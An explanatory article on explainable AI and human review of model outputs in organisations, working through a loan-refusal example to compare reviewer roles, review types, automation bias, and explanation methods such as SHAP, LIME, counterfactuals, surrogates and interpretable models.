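# Explainable AI and review interfaces for overseeing models in organisations

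## Who reviews a model's outputs and what they need to know

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research and engineering that gives people information about why an AI model produced an output, or about how the model behaves in general. It grew out of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs whose hand-written rules could also serve as explanations. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, when organisations adopted neural networks and other models whose workings people can't inspect and understand directly. Much of its practical use is in oversight. Companies and public bodies ask staff to check their models' outputs, and explanations are supposed to help them do this.

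There are two broad kinds of model. A predictive model turns a record of facts into a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default or a pump will break down. A language model produces text, and an agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps. A large organisation runs many models at once. Banks in the United States commonly keep an inventory of every model they use or are building, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covers predictive models but leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are too new and change too quickly.

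### One loan application

A woman with high debt and one missed payment applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model takes in her *features* (inputs such as income, debt and number of missed payments) and returns a 0.90 probability of default. The bank's rule is to refuse any application that scores above 0.50, but a loan officer has to review the case and either accept or overturn the refusal before the letter goes out.

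If the model's probabilities are accurate, about one in ten applicants with a score of 0.90 would have repaid. The officer has to find out whether anything about this applicant, or about how the model calculated her score, suggests that she is one of them.

### The people around the model

The loan officer is a *reviewer*, a person whose job is to accept, change, reject or escalate a model's output. He knows lending but knows little about machine learning. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who need explanations by their domain knowledge and technical knowledge. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, have high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, and developers have the reverse. Validators have a moderate amount of each, and the patients or customers affected by the output have little of either. These groups also have different goals.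 The developer wants to find and fix faults, while the loan applicant wants to understand or contest a refusal.

Dhar and colleagues count auditors and compliance officers as validators, but bank regulators distinguish validation from audit. The Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who know enough to find a flaw, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed. The independent validator does this, normally before the bank first uses the model. An internal auditor examines whether the bank's checking is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, without repeating the validator's work. The manager responsible for the lending results tends to ask about methods and assumptions when the results surprise him.

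These groups can want conflicting things from an explanation. Auditors and regulators look for formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this may clash with end users' desire for simplicity and managers' need to build trust. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers need access to the full model for debugging while end users get curated explanations, so someone in the organisation has to curate them.

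A reviewer's job title is only a rough guide to what they need to know. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports on interviews in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not theirs. A loan officer who sees three strange refusals in a week may start to ask, as a validator would, whether the model is working properly. Reviewers also work with colleagues. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that research has concentrated on the individual user and mostly neglected the organisation, where specialists interpret outputs together and negotiate over what to do with them.

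### Four kinds of review

The officer in the example gives *approval before a decision takes effect*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls this real-time oversight, in which a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. This kind of review gives the reviewer the most power over the case, but it also takes the most time because someone has to review every refusal.

*Review after the decision* starts when the applicant complains about a refusal the bank has already sent. By then she has gone without her loan for some weeks, but her complaint may contain facts the model never received, so the reviewer can have more information than the officer did. Online platforms also work this way. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, describes how European rules bring qualified staff into content moderation only after the automated decision.

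In *checks on a sample*, a reviewer reads a selection of finished cases, and no decision is delayed for the review. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) do something similar when they go through records of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. By then a bad answer has already reached the student, so the correction can only help later students. The bank can estimate how often the model goes wrong from a random sample, but not from complaints, because people rarely complain about loans they got.

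*Monitoring of the whole system* means watching patterns across all cases, such as the share of refusals, the default rate on granted loans, and whether new applications still resemble the training data. The main worry is *drift*, a change over time in the data or in the relation between the data and the outcome. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example, in which one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while doctors judge the outputs that need medical knowledge. Neither job can replace the other, because the officer cannot see from a single file that refusals in one town have doubled, and someone watching only the totals will not find out that an applicant's missed payment was a clerical error.

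Most organisations need a mixture of oversight arrangements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises them to fit the mixture to the risk. It asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where a system could seriously affect people's rights, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).

### The questions reviewers ask

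An explanation is an answer to a question. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) used that idea in *Questioning the AI* to build a question bank with nine categories. They started with the questions that existing methods could answer, then added others about data, output and performance. They used the bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. The table applies each category to the loan. Its last column links the interview findings to the roles described above and is partly inference.

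| Category | The question in the loan case | Who is likely to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did this applicant score 0.90? | Officer, applicant |
| Why not | Why did she not get approval, when a similar applicant did? | Officer, applicant |
| What if | What would the score be with half the debt? | Officer, developer |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would bring her under 0.50? | Applicant, officer |
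| How to still be this | How far could her file change with the refusal still standing? | Validator, developer |
| How (the model in general) | Which features matter most across all applicants? | Developer, validator, manager |
| Input | Whose loans did the developers train the model on? | Validator, new officer |
| Output | What does 0.90 mean, and what should the officer do with it? | New officer |
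| Performance | How often is the model wrong, and for which applicants? | Validator, auditor, manager |

When the designers ranked the categories, they often put questions about a particular decision first. Users of every product had asked such questions, typically after an output they did not expect. A surprised person usually has another outcome in mind, which many explanations don't address. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, complained that LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, could report that an item would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better. An officer who reads that debt drove the 0.90 will similarly want to know whether less debt would have changed the result.

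Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, especially among users without a background in AI. The designers doubted that an accuracy figure helps anyone decide what to do with a particular case. "What if" and "how to be that" questions were also rare, with only three examples from users in all the interviews. This is weak evidence of low demand, because few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and the designers could think of uses for them once they saw the cards. Questions about the model in general came mostly from people who worked in quality control, could adjust the model, or had analytical training.

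All of this evidence comes from designers at one company recalling what their users had asked. Later studies asked users directly. For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned model that would predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions, and collected 54 questions. One participant with long experience of AI asked twelve of them. She first asked why a patient was at risk, then what had worked for patients with the same profile, and finally what the make-up of the training data was, so that she could tell when to rely on her own experience.

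Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians think aloud while using an image search tool. The question bank's 49 questions did not cover everything they heard, so they added 11 more. Several are basic, such as what a given button does. Two of the additions, who is responsible for the system and how updates have affected it, matter for any organisation that keeps a model running for years.

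### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *local explanation* covers one prediction, such as the applicant's 0.90. A *global explanation* covers how the model behaves across many inputs. Dhar and colleagues assign global explanations mainly to developers and validators, and local ones to operators and the people affected. That division is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't fit the participant who asked about training data, because she wanted general facts about the model to help her judge single cases. A loan officer who knows that the training data contained few self-employed people has a reason to look harder at a self-employed applicant's score, and a local explanation of that score may not mention this.

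The source of an explanation also matters. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that people can read its own rules or weights as the explanation. A credit scorecard is one example, because the points it adds and subtracts for each feature are the calculation itself. For a model that nobody can read this way, a separate method computes a *post hoc explanation* after training. This explanation describes the model's calculation, and the description can be wrong.

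*Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the bank's model puts most weight on the applicant's postcode because many borrowers from her area defaulted in the training data. The explanation tool shows the officer a sentence that gives high debt and a missed payment as the reasons for the score. Any experienced lender would have given the same reasons, so the officer finds the explanation convincing and accepts the refusal. But if he entered a much lower debt and ran the model again, the score would stay above 0.50, while changing only the postcode would bring it below. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful to how the model produced the score. As a result, the applicant may spend a year paying off her debt,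 apply again and be refused again.

A faithful explanation would have put the postcode first. The officer would rightly have found that odd, and it would have given him a reason to question the refusal and call the validator. Product teams do not always welcome such doubts. Some designers interviewed by Liao and colleagues worried about showing a rationale that users would think wrong or out of date, and one feared that a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent". A team with that worry has a motive to prefer explanations that users will readily accept.

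An interpretable model removes much of this danger, because anyone can see the weight on the postcode in the scorecard. But *GFGE* (2026) points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. A scorecard with forty rows may suit the developer but leave the applicant unsure what to change.

### Why a human check can fail

*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so aiming for it is different from trying to make people trust the model more. Liao and colleagues found that product teams mostly worried about too little trust. Herrmann writes that too little trust leads to inefficiency, while too much can lead to serious harm.

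How often a loan officer agrees with a model shows very little about whether the officer catches its mistakes. If the model refuses a hundred applicants and five of those refusals are mistakes, an officer who accepts every refusal is right ninety-five times but misses all five mistakes, which it was the officer's job to catch. These mistakes are also hard to discover later, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

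Part of the problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) lists the misconceptions that a 2025 EDPS report set out to correct, including the idea that automation doesn't affect human judgement. System outputs can nudge people towards a decision and reinforce biases they already had. If the 0.90 is at the top of the screen, the officer sees it before he reads any of the application. Habit adds to this, because after two hundred refusals that looked right, he pays less attention to the next one.

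Reviewers also need enough time. An officer with eighty refusals to review in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time and what liability they carry, because without good answers reviewers only rubber-stamp the outputs. The law firm DLA Piper describes the same problem in organisations that must show human oversight under European law, where a policy places a person "in the loop" but the workflow gives them little time or information. Incentives can do as much harm as a lack of time. If a manager requires written reasons for overturning a refusal but not for accepting one, the officer will find it easier to agree with the model.

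More time would not help an officer who has no information independent of the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* separates oversight in which the person and the system each form their own judgement from oversight in which the system's representations partly make up the person's judgement. An officer who sees only the score, the threshold and a list of features that raised the score is doing the second kind. He can check whether the reasons are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true of the applicant. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the model. He needs another source for facts about her, such as a bank statement or a phone call. The call might reveal that the missed payment was a direct debit that failed while she was changing banks.

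## Methods for explaining predictions

The loan officer's software could explain the 0.90 score in at least half a dozen ways, each suited to a different question. Most of these treat the model as a function. The software feeds it altered applications and records the resulting scores, so nobody has to understand the model's inner workings.

To compare the methods, suppose the bank's model gives the following default probabilities to applicants who differ from the woman only in debt and missed payments.

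| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One missed payment | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Under the 0.50 rule, the bank approves the applicant in the top row and refuses the one in the bottom row. High debt adds 0.20 to the score of someone with a clean payment record and 0.35 to the score of someone with a missed payment, so no single number describes the effect of debt in this model. Explanation methods still produce a single number, and they calculate it in different ways.

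### SHAP

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for how much that feature changed one prediction. One of the most widely used attribution methods is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions overlap. For a model that scores applicants, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between one applicant's score and a reference applicant's score.

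The software needs the model, the applicant's file and the reference. It builds hybrid files that take some features from the applicant and the rest from the reference, and scores each one. Write $v(S)$ for the score of the hybrid whose features in the set $S$ come from the applicant, and $N$ for the full set of $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

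The term in square brackets is the change in score when feature $j$ switches from the reference's value to the applicant's, after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the features could switch.

Take as the reference an applicant with low debt and no missed payment, who scores 0.20. With two features there are only two orders, so

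$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.40-0.20)+(0.90-0.55)\big] = 0.275$$

$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.55-0.20)+(0.90-0.40)\big] = 0.425$$

The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.20 and 0.90. The officer usually sees them as a bar chart with the longest bar on top.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the gap has three properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Roughly, the values add up to the prediction, an absent feature has a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof shows how to divide the gap for a given $v$, but not how to define $v$.

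It also doesn't make the values a guide to action. The applicant might subtract 0.425 from 0.90, get 0.475 and conclude that clearing the missed payment would bring approval. It would, but her actual score would be 0.40, not 0.475, so she predicted the decision correctly only by luck. In all the models below, debt has a value of 0.275 and the missed payment has a value of 0.425.

| | Neither problem | High debt only | Missed payment only | Both | What would bring approval |
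|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Clearing the missed payment |
| A second model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Either change |
| A third model | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Only both changes together |

An applicant who sees only the bar chart cannot tell which of these models was used, but the officer can find out in a minute by changing one value and scoring the file again.

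**Reference data.** Suppose the bank's developer picks a different reference, an applicant who also has high debt but no missed payment. Debt now gets 0 and the missed payment gets 0.50, because the two people differ only in the missed payment. Both charts are correct, but the first compares the woman with a low-risk customer and the second with an indebted customer who pays on time. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common references, including the population average, a sample of the training data, and zero for every feature, which in a credit model would describe an applicant aged zero with no income. They conclude that an attribution means something only relative to such choices, so whoever reports it should report them too. A screen for loan officers needs at least a line such as "compared with the average approved applicant".

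**Correlated features.** Hybrid files can describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model never saw anyone like that in training, so its score for them may be arbitrary. A developer can avoid such hybrids by defining $v(S)$ as the average score of real applicants who share the features in $S$. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions give the same values only if the features are independent of each other. But the second definition can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If debts are higher in the woman's postcode, knowing her postcode raises the expected score, so the postcode gets a share of the credit even when the model doesn't use it. A validator who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes should therefore choose the hybrids.

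Correlation between features can also hide one that matters. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a combination of five models on public data about 32,581 loan applications. A record of earlier default was among the strongest predictors in their simple linear model, but SHAP ranked it sixteenth of seventeen inputs in the combined model. Their explanation is that the combined model gets this information from the loan grade, which already reflects credit history. A refusal letter based on those attributions would describe the model accurately but leave out the earlier default.

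The last difficulty is the amount of computation, since a model with 20 features has more than a million possible hybrids per applicant. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, therefore scores only a sample of them, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision-tree models to compute the values faster.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates the model near one applicant with a simpler model that people can read. The software generates a few thousand made-up applicants by varying the woman's file at random, and the bank's model scores each of them. It then gives more weight to those who resemble her and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the scores. In symbols, with $f$ for the bank's model, $x$ for the woman's file and $z$ for a made-up applicant, LIME picks

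$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-\lVert z-x\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated formulas, which keeps the list of features short. The *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the made-up applicants become less like her. The officer sees the coefficients of $g^*$, again as bars.

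The loan case can be fitted by hand if LIME uses each of the four combinations once and there is no penalty. With a very wide kernel, all four count equally, and the coefficients are 0.275 for debt and 0.425 for the missed payment, the same as the Shapley values. As the kernel narrows, the weight on the applicant who differs from the woman in both respects falls towards zero, and the coefficients approach 0.35 and 0.50. Only the kernel width, which the officer never sees, has changed; the model and the woman are the same. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still have no agreed way to choose this width. A model whose behaviour changes sharply across inputs needs a narrow kernel, but often nobody knows beforehand how sharply it changes.

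The random sampling also means that two runs on the same file can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each picking the top five features. Only three features appeared every time, and their order varied. A developer can fix the random seed so that the officer always gets the same chart, but this only hides the variation. Running LIME many times and showing the features that recur would be more informative.

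Like SHAP, LIME has trouble with correlated features. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME's usual sampling ignores these correlations, so many of the made-up applicants are implausible. LIME's coefficients are also easy to misread in the same way as SHAP's values. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists changing one's own data according to LIME's importance scores as a misuse of the method.

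### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a *counterfactual explanation*, a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and discussed how far it helps people to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. One can write the search as a constrained minimisation:

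$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.50,\ \ x' \in A$$

Here $x'$ is the altered file, $d$ measures how far it is from the real one, and $A$ is the set of changes the bank considers possible. A common choice for $d$ divides each change by how much that feature usually varies, then adds up the results, so that a year of age and a pound of income don't count the same.

If the search may change only one of the woman's two problems, it finds that clearing the missed payment lowers her score to 0.40, and she is approved. Lowering her debt leaves her score at 0.55, and she is still refused. Anyone can confirm this by re-scoring the altered file, so a counterfactual is unlikely to misstate what the model does. But it covers only one point and doesn't show the officer how the model behaves elsewhere.

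Counterfactuals more often fail because nobody could act on them. The woman cannot go back and make the missed payment on time. If the entry in her record is a mistake, the counterfactual has shown the officer which fact to check. If the entry is correct, she can only wait until it drops off her record. The set $A$ is meant to rule out such advice, along with "be five years younger" and "have a longer credit history by March". Once the bank excludes past events, the debt is the only one of the two features she can change, and lowering it is not enough. The search must then try other features, such as the size of the loan, or report that no change within her control would have altered the decision, which is more useful to her than a list of impossible changes.

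Even a feasible change can be poor advice. The search treats features as independent, but a person who uses her savings to pay off a debt changes two at once. Several different changes may be about equally small, and the software must choose which to show. The smallest change may also exploit a quirk in the model, because attackers look for weaknesses in the same way, by searching for the smallest change that flips an output. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, disturbing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability by 0.078 on average and by 0.33 at most. An applicant could cross the threshold in such a model through a trivial change unrelated to her ability to repay. Counterfactuals also often lie just past the approval threshold, so a retrained model may refuse someone who did exactly what the letter suggested.

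### Similar past cases

Loan officers often compare applicants with people they remember, and software can do this systematically. It measures the distance between a new applicant's file and every past file, then shows the officer the closest few with their outcomes. Comparing the contents of the files directly finds only applicants who look similar on paper. To find applicants the model treats alike, some versions instead measure distance by how the model processes each file, for example by whether two applicants end up in the same branches of its decision trees.

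The officer can understand this format without knowing statistics, but he can still read too much into it. If he sees five past applicants who each had a 0.90 risk of default, the chance that all five defaulted is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so he will often see at least one who repaid, even when the woman's score is accurate. The past cases near 0.90 are also unusual, since the bank has outcomes only for the few applicants who got a loan anyway, perhaps because an officer had a good reason to overrule the model. Finally, the bank may have to remove so much detail to protect these past customers that the comparison loses its value.

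### Partial dependence plots and surrogate models

A *partial dependence plot* is a global explanation that covers one feature at a time. To plot debt, the software takes a large set of real files, sets everybody's debt to the same value, averages the scores, and repeats the calculation for each value of debt. With $n$ files, the height of the curve at debt $s$ is

$$\text{PD}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s,\ \text{other features of applicant } i)$$

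Suppose one in five of the bank's applicants has a missed payment and the rest have none. The average score is then 0.27 with low debt and 0.50 with high debt, so the plot shows a rise of 0.23. But the score rises by 0.20 for applicants with a clean record and by 0.35 for those with a missed payment, like the woman. A plot with one line per applicant would show the two groups. Setting everyone's debt to one value also creates unrealistic files, much like SHAP's hybrids.

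A *global surrogate* is a simple model that approximates the complex one across all its inputs. The developer collects the complex model's outputs for many files, trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree, on those outputs, and measures how often the two models agree. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) use such a tree alongside TreeSHAP in *FMMO*, a system for monitoring deployed models. They combine the two because a feature with a modest effect on each case can still matter a great deal across a population.

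High agreement between a surrogate and a model can mislead a validator. In the loan case, a tree with the single question "any missed payment?" reproduces all four of the bank's decisions. A validator who measured agreement on decisions would record 100% and might conclude that the model ignores debt, although debt moves the score by up to 0.35. If the bank later raised its threshold to 0.60, the tree would refuse people whom the model approves. A validator should therefore compare the surrogate with the model's scores as well as its decisions, separately for the groups of applicants that matter most. Even a surrogate that is right for 95% of applicants can be wrong about the applicant an officer is reviewing.

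### When methods disagree

If the officer sees a SHAP explanation and the validator uses LIME, they may get different reasons for the same refusal. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations, mostly from methods like SHAP and LIME. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists objected when the top features differed, came in a different order or pointed in opposite directions, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods measure in different units. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

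The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes). They tested the methods on records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news articles, and photographs. They used enough samples for each method's results to stabilise, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of people. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, whose records have 20 features, compared with seven for the defendants. On the news articles, fewer than one in ten of the top words usually had the same rank in two explanations. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on photographs,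 with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), so disagreement varies a lot with the kind of data.

In a final experiment, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for one prediction and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition pick the more plausible explanation, which may be the less faithful one. The paper also reports that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements at work or had no way to resolve them. That figure comes from 14 people, so it shows that the problem exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

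Pratama and Tseng more recently found similar results in credit data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Part of the difference may come from the samples, because they computed SHAP for 100 applicants and LIME for 50. They had planned to average the two methods for a more reliable result, but concluded that the average of two conflicting rankings is "not the consensus of anything".

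*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. In 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, about 35% of the pairs of models that made the same predictions had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. Two models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more than a tree-based model and a linear one. The paper treats models as equivalent if they reach the same yes-or-no decisions, but their scores can still differ, as those of the one-question tree and the bank's model do. Some of the disagreement therefore probably reflects real differences in how the models work. The reasons in the applicant's letter still depend on which of several equally good models the bank bought.

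Sarpong and Commey think that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because each method answers a slightly different question. This is persuasive for SHAP with two different references, but less so for two runs of LIME with the same settings, which differ only because of noise. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes the more practical approach of training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare the officer some confusion, but both methods could still be wrong when they agree.

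### Testing faithfulness

A validator can test an explanation against the model itself by replacing the features it ranks highest and re-scoring the file. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a sample of cases and rank the features of each one according to the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature with its reference value, re-score the file, then do the same with the top two, the top three and so on.
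3. Repeat this with features picked at random, and with those at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Compare the average change in score. If the explanations are faithful, replacing the top features should move the scores much more than replacing the others.

In the loan case, replacing the missed payment lowers the score by 0.50 and replacing the debt lowers it by 0.35, so SHAP's ranking passes the test. The test would also have shown that the explanation citing debt and a missed payment instead of the postcode was wrong, because replacing both would have left the score high.

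Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems. If the validator uses the same reference values as SHAP did, the test favours SHAP over methods based on other choices. Correlated features can make a good explanation fail, because a model without the record of earlier defaults can still infer them from the loan grade. Replacing groups of related features together reduces this problem. The altered files may also be unlike anything in the training data. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on files that look artificial. Pratama and Tseng cite work showing that this trick can work against both SHAP and LIME.

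Testing an explanation by removing features from a person's file can produce unrealistic files. One way to address this is "remove and retrain", which means retraining the model without the features the explanation ranked highest and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Krishna and colleagues point out that people often use explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, so they cannot retrain it. The retrained model is also different from the one whose decision was being explained.

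Another check is to run the explanation method on a model whose workings are already known. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using health survey data and a model with exact feature importances. The correlation between KernelSHAP's ranking and the true ranking was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's correlation stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten. These figures describe importance averaged over many people, so they don't show how often either method is wrong about a single person. LIME's poor result may be partly because it measures a slope, while the exact importances measure contributions.

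### Interpretable models and Rudin's argument

All these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should instead build models that people can understand, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause great harm. A post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and the officer has no way of knowing whether it is wrong for this applicant.

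The oldest interpretable model in lending is the *scorecard*. It usually comes from logistic regression, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of default, and the bank rounds these amounts to points. The officer can therefore work out by hand how a different debt would change the woman's score. The linear model is still the standard reference in credit scoring practice, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026).

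A simple scorecard cannot represent everything in the loan case, however. High debt on its own multiplies the odds of default by 2.7, and a missed payment on its own multiplies them by 4.9. A scorecard that matched the first three probabilities would multiply the two and give the woman about 0.77, where the bank's model gives 0.90. *Generalised additive models* are more flexible. They replace each fixed number of points with a curve, and some add terms for pairs of features:

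$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The validator can plot every curve and pair term. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a model of this kind that learns its curves from many small decision trees. With a pair term for debt and missed payments, it could reproduce all four of the bank's probabilities exactly.

The most common reply to Rudin is that interpretable models are less accurate, and Pratama and Tseng's results support it. On 6,517 test applications, logistic regression missed 473 defaults and wrongly flagged 570 people who repaid, while their combined model missed 364 and wrongly flagged only 40. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), logistic regression was also clearly worse than XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, at separating defaulters from other borrowers. Accuracy matters to applicants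 too, because a bank that accepted this lower accuracy would refuse many more people who would have repaid.

Both studies used plain logistic regression as their interpretable model, so they don't show whether an additive model would have closed the gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared an EBM, which is an additive model, with nine other models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans, predicting who had had a heart attack. The EBM scored 0.843 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, and the best model scored 0.844. But plain logistic regression scored 0.841, so there was hardly any gap to close. Whether a transparent model is less accurate seems to depend on the data, and a bank can find out only by training both kinds of model on its own records. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) includes the complaint that most people never try.

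In the same health study, the EBM caught 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's at a single threshold. Its readable terms let the researchers see that sex affected the predictions through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. By editing those terms and adjusting each group's baseline, they reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even on XGBoost, but with the EBM anyone could inspect exactly what had changed.

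Other replies accept Rudin's preference but limit where it applies. Some banks buy their models from a supplier and cannot replace them. Images and long texts have no short list of meaningful features to put on a scorecard. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model, and a signal too rough for a refusal letter can still be good enough for finding faults. An interpretable model can also mislead people about the world. The points for debt describe how the model uses debt, but paying it off may improve the woman's score without making her more likely to repay.

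For a decision like the loan, whoever wants to use an opaque model should have to justify it. The features are few and meaningful, the applicant is owed a reason, and the bank can measure how much accuracy it would give up with an interpretable model before choosing. If it would give up a lot, the bank has a case for the opaque model, but it also has to run the faithfulness tests and document the reference data and settings.

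### Which method answers which question

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matches five kinds of explanation for a loan approval task to categories from Liao, Gruen and Miller's question bank. The table adapts this matching and adds LIME, similar cases and interpretable models.

| Method | Question it answers | What the officer or validator sees in the loan case | What to check first |
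|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Why this score and not the reference's? | Debt 0.275, missed payment 0.425 | Which reference, and which features are correlated |
| LIME | Why, judging by similar inputs? | Coefficients that depend on the kernel width | Whether repeated runs agree |
| Counterfactual | Why not approval? How to be that? | "With no missed payment, the score would be 0.40" | Whether the applicant could make the change |
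| Re-scoring with other values | What if? How to still be this? | Low debt gives 0.55, still a refusal | Whether the altered file is realistic |
| Similar past cases | What happened to people like her? | A few past files with their outcomes | How the software measures similarity, and whose outcomes are missing |
| Partial dependence plot | How does debt affect scores in general? | An average rise from 0.27 to 0.50 | Whether the average hides different groups |
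| Global surrogate | How does the model decide overall? | A small tree that starts with missed payments | Agreement on scores as well as decisions |
| Scorecard or additive model | Why, how and what if | The points or curves that produce the score | Accuracy against an opaque model on the bank's own data |

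## Methods for explaining language models and agents

The bank also uses a language model to summarise contracts. One of its lawyers receives a one-page summary of a 20-page contract with a software supplier and has to decide whether her colleagues can rely on it. She wants to know whether each statement is true, where in the contract it comes from, and whether the summary leaves out anything important.

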